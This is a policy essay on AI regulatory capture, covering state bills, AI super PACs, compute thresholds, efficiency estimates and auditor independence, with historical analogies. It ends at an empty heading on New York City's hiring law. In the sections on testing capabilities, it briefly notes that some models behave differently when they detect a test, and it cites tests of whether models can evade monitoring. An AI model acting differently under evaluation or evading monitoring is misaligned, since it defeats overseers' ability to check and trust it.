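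Opponents of data centres can more easily overcome Olson's collective action problem because the noise, the construction and the fear of higher electricity bills are concentrated in particular places. In November 2026, 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, report that Democrats used voters' unease about data centres in their winning campaigns for the Texas governorship and a Senate seat in Ohio. People designing model tests in 2023 would have had little reason to consider electricity bills. These voters also have different goals from safety researchers. Limiting construction does not improve audits, so voters' anger at AI companies adds to the support for oversight only if politicians put data centre limits and AI oversight in the same programme.

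The populist right is torn between distrust of large technology companies and loyalty to a president who favours light regulation. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* relays a report that Trump officials pressed Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop AI safety and transparency bills. The best-documented case of this kind is in Utah.

### Utah's HB 286

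Doug Fiefia, a Republican who once worked as a sales manager at Google, entered the Utah House of Representatives in January 2025. His AI Transparency Act, HB 286, covered developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and put the heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), these large developers would have had to publish a safety plan, and also a child protection plan if they ran a chatbot that had a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably reach. They would have had 15 days to report safety incidents to a state office. The bill would also have given whistleblowers the right to sue.

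Utah's HB 286 passed a House committee without a dissenting vote. On 12 February 2026, the White House wrote to the Republican majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate.

The letter went to a leader with considerable influence over what the Senate would consider, a way of stopping a bill that takes little effort. It did not suggest amendments, and sending it avoided waiting for a federal law to override the bill. Broadband Breakfast credits the White House with helping to stop the bill, though the Senate might have rejected it anyway.

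Fiefia then ran for the state Senate, where HB 286 had died. A week before the primary, he joined 202 other state lawmakers from 42 states in a letter against a proposed three-year federal freeze on state AI laws. On 23 June he beat the sitting Republican senator, Dan McCay, by 69.5% to 30.5%, and he will join the Senate in 2027. Opposing the White House on AI clearly did not stop Republican voters from choosing him, but the result does not show that they chose him because of HB 286.

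By 2023 Republicans already disagreed among themselves about social media companies, so a designer could have expected a similar disagreement about AI. It would have been much harder to predict that a White House would intervene against a single bill in a state its own party controls.

### The super PACs and the 2026 midterms

A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in 2026. Leading the Future, backed by Andreessen's venture capital firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light federal regulation. Public First wants stricter oversight. *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that Public First's affiliate, Public First Action, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

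NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives these totals, with two of Leading the Future's races still uncalled:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Winners | 41 | 10 |

The number of winning candidates a group backs is a poor measure of its influence. Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats, and most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to a WIRED report summarized in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. It spent more than $4.1 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

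Leading the Future's best-known success was the defeat of Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, in a Democratic congressional primary in June. It spent $8 million against him, less than the $15 million Public First spent supporting him. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, both won seats in Congress with Public First's help.

Both networks had largely stopped spending on candidates by the general election. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the two had spent $50.7 million on primaries and that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Public dislike of AI made industry support less attractive. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and 56% called AI and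 data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, but they gained ground almost everywhere, so the effect of AI is hard to separate from the national swing.

Campaign spending also does not guarantee loyalty. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the Florida governorship but came out in favour of state AI regulation. Two of the group's own donors also pulled back. Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected, and the investor Ron Conway, its only named Democratic funder, said he would not give again.

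These figures don't measure deterrence. If a legislator sees $8 million spent against Bores and decides not to introduce a bill, that decision won't appear in any election result. A donor who wants no law also benefits from the Senate's 60-vote requirement, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the new Democratic majority at 56, and 41 senators are enough to block a bill.

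A designer could have foreseen the industry's super PAC by the end of 2023, when Andreessen's firm announced that it would support candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who did not. Yet when Wei and colleagues interviewed experts a few weeks later, the experts in only four of the 17 interviews identified donations and gifts as an important channel of influence. It would have been much harder to foresee that an AI company would fund a rival network that supports regulation.

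### What researchers have measured

Wei and colleagues interviewed experts in January and February 2024 and contacted nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each expert a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most. Agenda-setting, which includes persuading officials that the main issue is a race with China, came up in 15 interviews. Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13, influence through academia in ten, and control of information in nine. Seven experts mentioned the prestige of technology executives, and seven mentioned the media.

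These counts reflect which channels a small group of informed outsiders considered important, and a channel can be important without changing any policy. Most interviewees did not think American AI policy was captured at the time, although many worried about the industry's influence. There was little policy to capture in early 2024, so the finding may be weak evidence about 2026.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms that enable capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Besides attempts to shape public debate, they most often found companies disregarding existing laws or interpreting them in contentious ways. The most common justification, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles.

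The numbers depend heavily on which articles the researchers read. Twenty-five came from a collection they had gathered because the articles were about capture. The other 75 came from a systematic search of Reuters coverage. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first set and 3% of the Reuters set. Coding was also difficult. Two people read each article separately and chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100. For 35 articles, they had no mechanism in common. They settled their differences by discussion.

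The list is also broad, including hyping a technology, complaining about unfair treatment and governments repeating industry arguments. Any of these might contribute to capture, but finding an example does not show that a policy changed or that the public was worse off as a result. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. The study is more useful as a catalogue of tactics to look for than as evidence of how often they succeed.

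*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined the written comments that American agencies usually invite from the public when they consider a rule. The researchers collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information, used a language model to extract the evidence cited, and compared different kinds of commenters. At equal length, universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles. This pattern does not fit the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material.

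Trade associations cited laws more than three times as often as individual businesses. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies describe their experience while their associations make the legal case. They also found that 38 organizations made more than half of the citations to a commenter's own work. Thirteen of these organizations were civil society groups and ten were businesses.

The study found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through comments alone. A company that can get a private meeting has less need to rely on written comments. The study also could not measure whether any comment changed a regulator's mind, since many of the proposals had not led to a rule. The earlier research it reviews is mixed. Some studies find that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules, while a study of 854 federal rules found that about two-thirds of agencies'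 references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

### Two accusations of capture

Critics of the industry say that companies weaken or prevent rules. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, add that companies can use safety research to do this. In their account, a developer promises to add safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability. It presents the tests as rigorous enough to support that promise, but when legislators propose binding rules, companies reply that the science of testing is too young. Governments and companies then pay for more research, which makes the voluntary promises look more credible and a law seem less urgent.

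Yew and Judge's examples include Anthropic's 2024 response to SB 1047, in which the company called the immaturity of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early", and a similar argument that OpenAI made to the US government in 2023. However, a test may be good enough for a company that can revise it every month and still be unsuitable for a statute. Yew and Judge do not argue that the safety measures are ineffective. Their evidence consists mainly of what companies have said, so it shows how the argument can work against regulation but does not establish that companies made it for that purpose.

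Companies' actions as the science matures are better evidence of their sincerity. In September 2026, OpenAI supported two California laws on AI audits and called for "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements. This is some evidence of its sincerity, though a national standard might also spare it from dealing with many state standards. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both audit laws because it feared a separate Californian regime. Disagreement between leading AI developers and the wider software industry was foreseeable in 2023, when IBM opposed a licensing agency at the same hearing where Altman proposed one.

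The opposite accusation is that safety-minded companies and their donors want rules that hurt their competitors. An opinion piece in The National Interest, *The Threat of “AI Safety” to American AI Leadership*, argues that a billionaire-backed network has outsized influence in Washington. The money is real, as Anthropic's donations to Public First Action show. Donors who sincerely fear a catastrophe can still push policy in a direction most people would not choose.

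The familiar accusation that large companies use regulation to keep out start-ups fits the recent bills poorly. HB 286 put its heaviest duties on companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. The use of AI rules against competitors came up in only three of Wei and colleagues' interviews, and two of those three experts doubted it. One said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars.

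A more plausible version is that large companies may want the law to require what they already do. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that such a law costs these companies little and forces competitors to catch up. The competitors harmed would be other large companies with weaker safety practices, or developers of open models, who cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. As with a costly licence, this is capture only if the required practices add little safety.

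Companies also have a reason to make this accusation whether or not it is true. The essay *Reverse regulatory capture* describes how an industry can oppose a rule by warning that the industry itself will capture it. Wei and colleagues question whether such warnings are sincere when they come from companies that would benefit from having no rule. A warning from an interested company can still be correct, so legislators have to check whom the bill's text would burden.

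## Compute thresholds: how a fixed number is outgrown, raised or supplemented

When a law uses a compute threshold, that number largely determines which companies must comply. Legislators can check it only against the models that exist when they vote, and three years later developers will be training models with better methods and more chips.

### The main thresholds

| | US Executive Order 14110 | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
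|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Dates | Signed October 2023, revoked January 2025 | Adopted 2024, duties since August 2025 | Signed September 2025, in force since January 2026 |
| Main duties | Tell the government about training runs, security and safety tests | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep models secure | Publish a report on each new frontier model and report critical incidents; larger companies also publish a safety framework |
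| Who may change the number | Secretary of Commerce | European Commission, unless the Parliament or the member states object | State legislature |

The American order used 10^26 operations as a temporary threshold until the commerce secretary set a permanent one, but the secretary never did. It set a lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, so its drafters already accepted that the same amount of computation can carry different risks.

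The EU can change its threshold most quickly. As *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes, the Commission can update it by delegated act, secondary legislation that does not need a full vote of the Parliament. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model poses none. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can make them.

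Other American legislators have followed California. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California's law with newer ones in New York and Illinois. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act also uses a threshold of 10^26, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes that most risks vary continuously while a threshold is a sharp cutoff, so a workable threshold is a compromise between what should get scrutiny and what regulators can measure. Nobody chose these figures because something dangerous happens exactly there. When negotiators settled on 10^25 in December 2023, the Commission thought it covered OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini.

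### The efficiency arithmetic

Suppose a developer needs 10^26 operations to reach a certain level of ability, and that better methods cut the requirement to a sixth each year. After t years the developer needs:

10^26 / 6^t

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold each year, then after three years a developer can match a model trained with 10^26 operations using only 10^26 / 216, or about 4.6 × 10^23. The new model falls far below the 10^26 threshold, although an equally capable model would have triggered the law in the first year. This policy drift makes the rule laxer even if its text stays the same.

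The sixfold rate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who put 179 models on a single scale of ability using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that:

ability = k × log(computation) + b

Here k is the gain from extra computation and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k, 0.168, comes from comparing models that Meta trained in the same way at different sizes. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives a factor of about 6 a year.

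The estimate is rough. Ho and colleagues had only three families of four models each, and one family implied a 4-fold yearly gain while another implied 20-fold. Their full range runs from 1 (no improvement) to 50. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) used an older figure of 3. The choice matters a great deal over three years:

| Yearly efficiency gain | Operations needed after three years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
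|---|---|---|
| 1× | 10^26 | Never |
| 3× | 3.7 × 10^24 | 25 months |
| 6× | 4.6 × 10^23 | 15 months |
| 50× | 8 × 10^20 | 7 months |

Ho and colleagues also left out distilled models, which learn from a stronger model's outputs. That made sense for measuring methods, but distillation is one of the cheaper ways to produce a capable model below a threshold.

Training runs have meanwhile grown. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts the historical doubling time for frontier systems at about six months, which means a 64-fold increase in three years. A developer that started with a run of 2 × 10^24 operations and kept that pace would cross the American threshold within three years, reaching 1.3 × 10^26. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models from 12 developers above the EU's threshold.

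So a fixed threshold can cover more models each year and still miss more of the abilities it was meant to identify. Which problem matters more depends on the purpose of the rule. Efficiency gains are a reason to lower a threshold meant to find models with dangerous abilities, while the growth of training runs is a reason to raise one meant to single out the few biggest developers. Legislators rarely have to say which purpose they intend when they pass the law, which makes later arguments about updating it hard to settle.

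### What developers disclosed in 2026

Training runs have grown less regularly than the historical average suggests. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported that GPT-5 used less computation than its predecessor in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. Had the earlier trend continued, it would have used about 10^27 operations.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. The forum user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, relays a clarification that the count includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks. A commenter there points out that since the disclosure covers only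 "most" of the models, Anthropic's largest may have exceeded 10^26 operations.

This matters for SB 53 because the law requires developers to publish a report on each new frontier model, defined as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Training one such model is enough to make a company a frontier developer. Anthropic accepts that the law covers it and published a compliance framework in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025). But it could apparently release a model that advances the frontier without having to publish a report on it, if training took no more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic publishes such reports anyway, so for now the gap matters mainly for companies that would prefer not to publish them.

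The older efficiency estimates may also be too low. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined data from 13 OpenAI models and found that their errors in predicting unseen text had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. More computation could explain part of that, but it apparently does not explain the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the evaluation group METR, which had access to the company's internal data, confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause.

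Compute thresholds have two further gaps that have little to do with efficiency. A model can often solve harder problems if it uses more compute while answering, and *Beyond Training* (2026) found that no existing regime accounts for this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that governments rely on developers to report how much compute they use and have no independent way to check.

### Raising the number

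The simplest amendment raises the threshold. This helps every developer between the old threshold and the new one. The largest developers are still covered, so they gain nothing directly and may lose a little, since their smaller competitors no longer have to comply.

Companies tried to raise the compute threshold before the EU's law existed. Wei and colleagues report that they also tried to widen the exemption for open-source models. The evidence for this is one interview and one press report, so it is better evidence that companies tried than of how extensive the effort was. In November 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy went further and proposed self-regulation through codes of conduct instead of binding duties for the most general models. France and Germany each had a promising developer, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively, and both companies had argued against strict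 rules. The final text kept both the binding duties and the compute threshold of 10^25.

The companies can try again with the Commission, and more is at stake now than in 2023. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would probably exempt most of the Claude models that Kaplan described, along with the small developers the change would ostensibly help.

### Adding a second condition

Legislators can instead keep the number and add a test of company size. The law then covers fewer companies than before if a developer must exceed both 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and more if exceeding either is enough.

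SB 53 applies its heaviest duties only to developers that meet a revenue condition as well as the compute threshold. Amendments added the revenue condition shortly before the bill passed, which helps start-ups and non-profits. It also means that a laboratory that spends $1.5 billion of its investors' money on a model and sells nothing has to report on its frontier models but does not have to publish a safety framework. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, describes the law as weakened after industry lobbying, with safety and liability provisions traded away. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found the same pattern across the states, where modest bills that mirrored industry practice became law and the strictest ones failed.

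Anthropic (2026) has proposed a framework for governments that would close the gap. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. This includes the laboratory with no sales, as well as a company that SB 53 misses entirely, with $2 billion in revenue and a best model that took 3 × 10^25 operations. A start-up with the same model would be exempt if its revenue and research spending were below those limits. An agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

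The proposal would burden Anthropic and its main competitors, and it would cover models that California's law currently does not. The Russian article *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики* (2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, objected to a draft federal bill from the company because a lower threshold could affect much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups. If the draft had the same revenue and spending conditions as the June framework, few start-ups would come close to meeting them.

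### Testing capabilities instead

The third option is to drop the compute threshold, or give it a smaller role, and apply duties to models that show dangerous abilities in tests. This meets Governor Newsom's objection, in vetoing SB 1047, that size is a poor guide to risk. Developers of large but harmless models would benefit, as would the public if tests caught dangerous small models that a compute threshold misses.

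Kaplan's post shows how a single input measure can mislead. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested that laboratories pace themselves partly by pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese summary of the post, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than OpenAI's o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of ability, while o3 scored 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan prefers to combine ability scores with tests of whether models can evade monitoring and with resident outside auditors.

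Tests have their own drawbacks. Somebody has to choose them, run them and decide what counts as a pass. A developer can count operations before training begins but can test a model only once it exists. Tests also give whoever designs them more influence over the law, and companies know the most about their own models. A company that wants to avoid duties has an incentive to make its tests less demanding, and some models behave differently when they detect a test.

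*Beyond Training* therefore recommends keeping compute thresholds as an early filter, with other checks to follow. Anthropic's framework likewise keeps a compute threshold for now and suggests a capability threshold later, as the computation needed for a dangerous model falls. In principle, a legislature could make the compute threshold fall automatically, as some states index their minimum wage to prices. This would be harder than indexing wages, because the estimates of AI efficiency run from 1 to 50, while statisticians can measure inflation to within a fraction of a percentage point.

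### Computer exports in the 1990s

The United States has already tried to regulate computing power with a fixed number. During the 1990s, it limited exports of computers by their speed, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In 1994 the Clinton administration raised the level at which a machine counted as a supercomputer from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS. The next year, it sorted countries into four tiers. For the third tier, which included China, India and Russia, sellers needed a licence above these speeds:

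| Announced | Military buyers | Civilian buyers |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

Computer makers pressed for these increases with good reason. Ordinary machines kept exceeding the limit, and a limit that covers office equipment wastes officials' time and shifts sales to foreign competitors. In 1999, Apple advertised a desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, as a supercomputer that the government would not let it sell in some countries.

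If computer speeds doubled every 18 months, a limit that kept pace with them from October 1995 to January 2002 would have risen about 18-fold. The civilian limit rose 27-fold, not far from that, but the military limit rose 95-fold. Much of the difference arose in August 2000, when the administration stopped distinguishing between civilian and military buyers, a policy change made in what looked like a routine update.

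In 1998 Congress's auditors, then called the General Accounting Office, reviewed the study behind the 1995 decision. They found that it had no empirical analysis to support its claim that such computers were uncontrollable, and that it had not assessed what countries of concern could do with them militarily. In 2000, however, the same office called the whole system ineffective, partly because buyers could link several permitted machines together to match a forbidden one. So the old number was obsolete, but officials still had not done the work needed to choose a new one. In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with a different measure of performance. Its later licences for AI chips have revived the basic approach.

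### The bank threshold and Silicon Valley Bank

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the financial crisis, subjected bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets to stricter supervision, including tougher stress tests and liquidity rules. In May 2018, Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion with votes from both parties. It let the Federal Reserve keep applying stricter standards to banks between $100 billion and $250 billion, but in 2019 the Fed relaxed the rules for most of them.

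Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) was one of the banks that benefited. Its chief executive, Greg Becker, had asked Congress for a higher threshold in 2015, when the bank had about $40 billion in assets. By the end of 2022 it had $209 billion, much of it in long-term bonds that had lost value as interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023, depositors withdrew $42 billion. They had requested another $100 billion for the next day, when regulators closed the bank.

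The Fed's own review, led by its vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr, appeared that April. It listed the bank's managers first among the causes and said that supervisors had been slow to see the problems and to force the bank to fix them. It also blamed the Fed's response to the 2018 law and a shift toward less assertive supervision. Under the earlier rules, SVB would have faced heightened supervision at least three years sooner, and in February 2023 it would have been about 17% short of the liquid assets those rules required. According to the review, stricter requirements might not have saved the bank but would have made it more resilient.

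Other official reviews gave the threshold less weight. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, pointed to risky management and to supervisors who found problems but did not escalate them in time. The Fed's inspector general found that supervision had not kept up with the bank's growth. Michelle Bowman, a Fed governor, objected that Barr's review was the work of one board member, and Randal Quarles, who had overseen the 2019 changes, denied that those changes were responsible.

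Defenders of the 2018 law reasonably argue that SVB might well have passed a stress test, since the Fed's severe scenario for 2022 assumed that interest rates would fall. A somewhat larger stock of liquid assets would not have covered $142 billion of withdrawals in two days. The stronger argument against the higher threshold is that three more years of close supervision before the run might have led the bank to hold fewer long-term bonds, though supervisors who knew about the problems in 2022 did not act on them quickly. The higher threshold probably contributed to the failure, but nobody has shown that the old one would have prevented it.

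### Telling maintenance from capture

Anyone who wants to raise a threshold can say that the old number is out of date and that updating it is routine maintenance, and often this is true. Wei and colleagues warn that accusations of regulatory capture made during a debate can be premature and counterproductive. A regulator who rejects every increase as a concession to industry will eventually be supervising ordinary office computers.

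A fair way to judge a new threshold is to identify the companies or models it would exempt and compare them with the original law's purpose. The revision is maintenance if they would have fallen outside that purpose when the law passed, and if someone other than the companies concerned has checked this. The revision should also address dangerous models below the threshold that the rule no longer covers, not only the harmless ones above it that companies complain about.

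The bank threshold fails this test by a wide margin. Consumer prices rose about 15% between 2010 and 2018, which would have justified raising the threshold from $50 billion to about $58 billion. Total American bank assets rose about 35%, which would have justified about $67 billion. Raising it to $250 billion required a different argument, that $50 billion had been too low from the start. Daniel Tarullo, then the Fed governor in charge of supervision, had said as much in 2014, but he suggested $100 billion. Two days after SVB closed, the government guaranteed all its deposits, saying its failure threatened the wider financial system. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that a bank of its size did not need the stricter rules.

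Failing the test does not prove capture, because the industry may not have caused the change. Becker's request to Congress shows what one bank wanted, but not why 67 senators voted for the bill. Some of them had smaller banks in their states and sincere doubts about the old figure.

For the EU, the test would require the Commission to examine the models between 10^25 and 10^26 before raising the threshold. Some are probably harmless, but Kaplan's disclosure suggests that others are among the most capable in the world. The Commission could raise the general threshold to release the harmless models and designate the capable ones individually to keep them covered. Companies that only want an outdated number corrected should have little objection.

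## Audits: what happens when the audited company chooses and pays the auditor

An audit is one way to check that developers above a compute threshold fulfil their duties. Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want to make AI audits mandatory. In nearly every existing audit market, the audited company hires the auditor, who therefore has a reason to produce a report the company will like.

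### Where influence enters

Companies can try to avoid the duty to be audited altogether. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits of large developers from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill in 2025. Some laws also leave companies to decide whether they are covered.

A company that needs an audit usually picks and pays the auditor. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests by the developers or by vendors they select. A law can forbid fees that depend on the result, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has an incentive to reach the result the client prefers.

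Control over access can threaten an auditor's independence as much as payment can. A developer may decide how long outsiders can test a model, whether they can try a version without its usual safeguards, and which employees they can question. METR said in 2025 that it had taken no payment from developers for its evaluations. But CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that a METR staff member told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies in order to keep working with them.

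If only the company receives the audit report, the company can ignore it. If the report is public, the company has more reason to argue over its wording. Even an honest report that reaches the regulator changes little if a bad result costs the company less than fixing the problem.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, introduced annual environmental audits for highly polluting plants. The rules were strict. Auditors needed a new certificate from the state's pollution regulator every two years and could lose it for filing false reports. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. But plants chose and paid their auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

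Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the old system. For the rest, chosen at random, the researchers made four changes over two years:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
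- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning the plants.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also repeated some readings at plants under the old system, without telling the auditors in advance. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit, but the repeat readings showed 59% over it. Auditors had reported 73% of plants as just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, but only 19% of the repeat readings fell in that range. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

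The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from recruiting better auditors.

Plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, probably because moderately dirty plants had little to fear from the regulator even when audits were honest. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

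Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay mattered, but the researchers did not randomize its timing. They tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300 per plant against costs of $1,300. They also warn that the colleges might have begun colluding with auditors if the system had run longer.

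A simplified version of their reasoning explains why the parts might need each other. Let g be what an auditor gains from a false report, q the chance of exposure and L the loss if exposed. False reporting pays when:

g > q × L

Suppose pleasing a client is worth $6 million in future contracts, and exposure would cost the auditor $40 million. If the chance of exposure is 5%, the expected loss is $2 million, so the auditor gains by lying. At 20%, the expected loss is $8 million, more than the contracts are worth. Random assignment reduces the gain from pleasing the client, and repeat readings raise the chance of exposure. Higher fees give the auditor more to lose, but this deters lying only if there is some chance of exposure.

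### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. For most of the twentieth century, they sold their ratings to investors. Moody's began charging the companies that issued bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. In 1975, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began using ratings to set capital requirements for securities firms, and counted only those from agencies it recognized. Other regulators adopted the same list. Bond issuers therefore needed ratings partly because of government rules, regardless of what investors thought of the ratings' quality.

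Moody's began charging bond issuers four years before S&P did, which allowed John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds in the 1970s. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's did. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase occurred mainly among bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality.

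The conflict of interest became more dangerous with mortgage securities, because a handful of investment banks put together most of them and each could take its next deal to a rival agency. Ordinary bonds came from thousands of companies, so losing one as a client did an agency little harm. The official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. Some of this was honest error, since few people expected house prices to fall across the whole country. But Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Griffin and Tang, who found that an agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team.

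In May 2010, the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Al Franken to have a board assign credit rating agencies to new mortgage securities and similar products. Negotiators on the final Dodd-Frank Act replaced this with a study and instructed the SEC to act on it. The SEC published the study in 2012 but never set up an assignment system, and issuers still choose and pay the agencies that rate their products.

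### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorizes manufacturers' employees to approve some of the work on its behalf. At Boeing, the FAA used to appoint these employees, and they reported to FAA staff. Starting in 2009, under a rule issued in 2005, Boeing chose them and they reported to Boeing managers. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked in this system, and an FAA office of roughly 45 people oversaw them.

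As Boeing developed the 737 MAX, the FAA delegated more of the certification work to the company. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA at first delegated 28 of 87 certification plans, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor had triggered software, called MCAS, that repeatedly pushed the nose down.

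The House transportation committee's September 2020 final report describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly. The pilot judged the result catastrophic. At least four of the Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew about this, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the authorized employees said they perceived potential undue pressure.

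Delegation was probably not the only cause. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. The pilots might have deceived an independent auditor as well. An expert committee appointed by the Transportation Department concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was effective and should be improved rather than replaced.

Congress tightened the system that December. The FAA now approves the employees individually, and interfering with their work can lead to penalties. In 2019, the FAA had also taken back the job of issuing the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX. In September 2025, it let Boeing resume issuing them on alternate weeks.

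### New York City's hiring law

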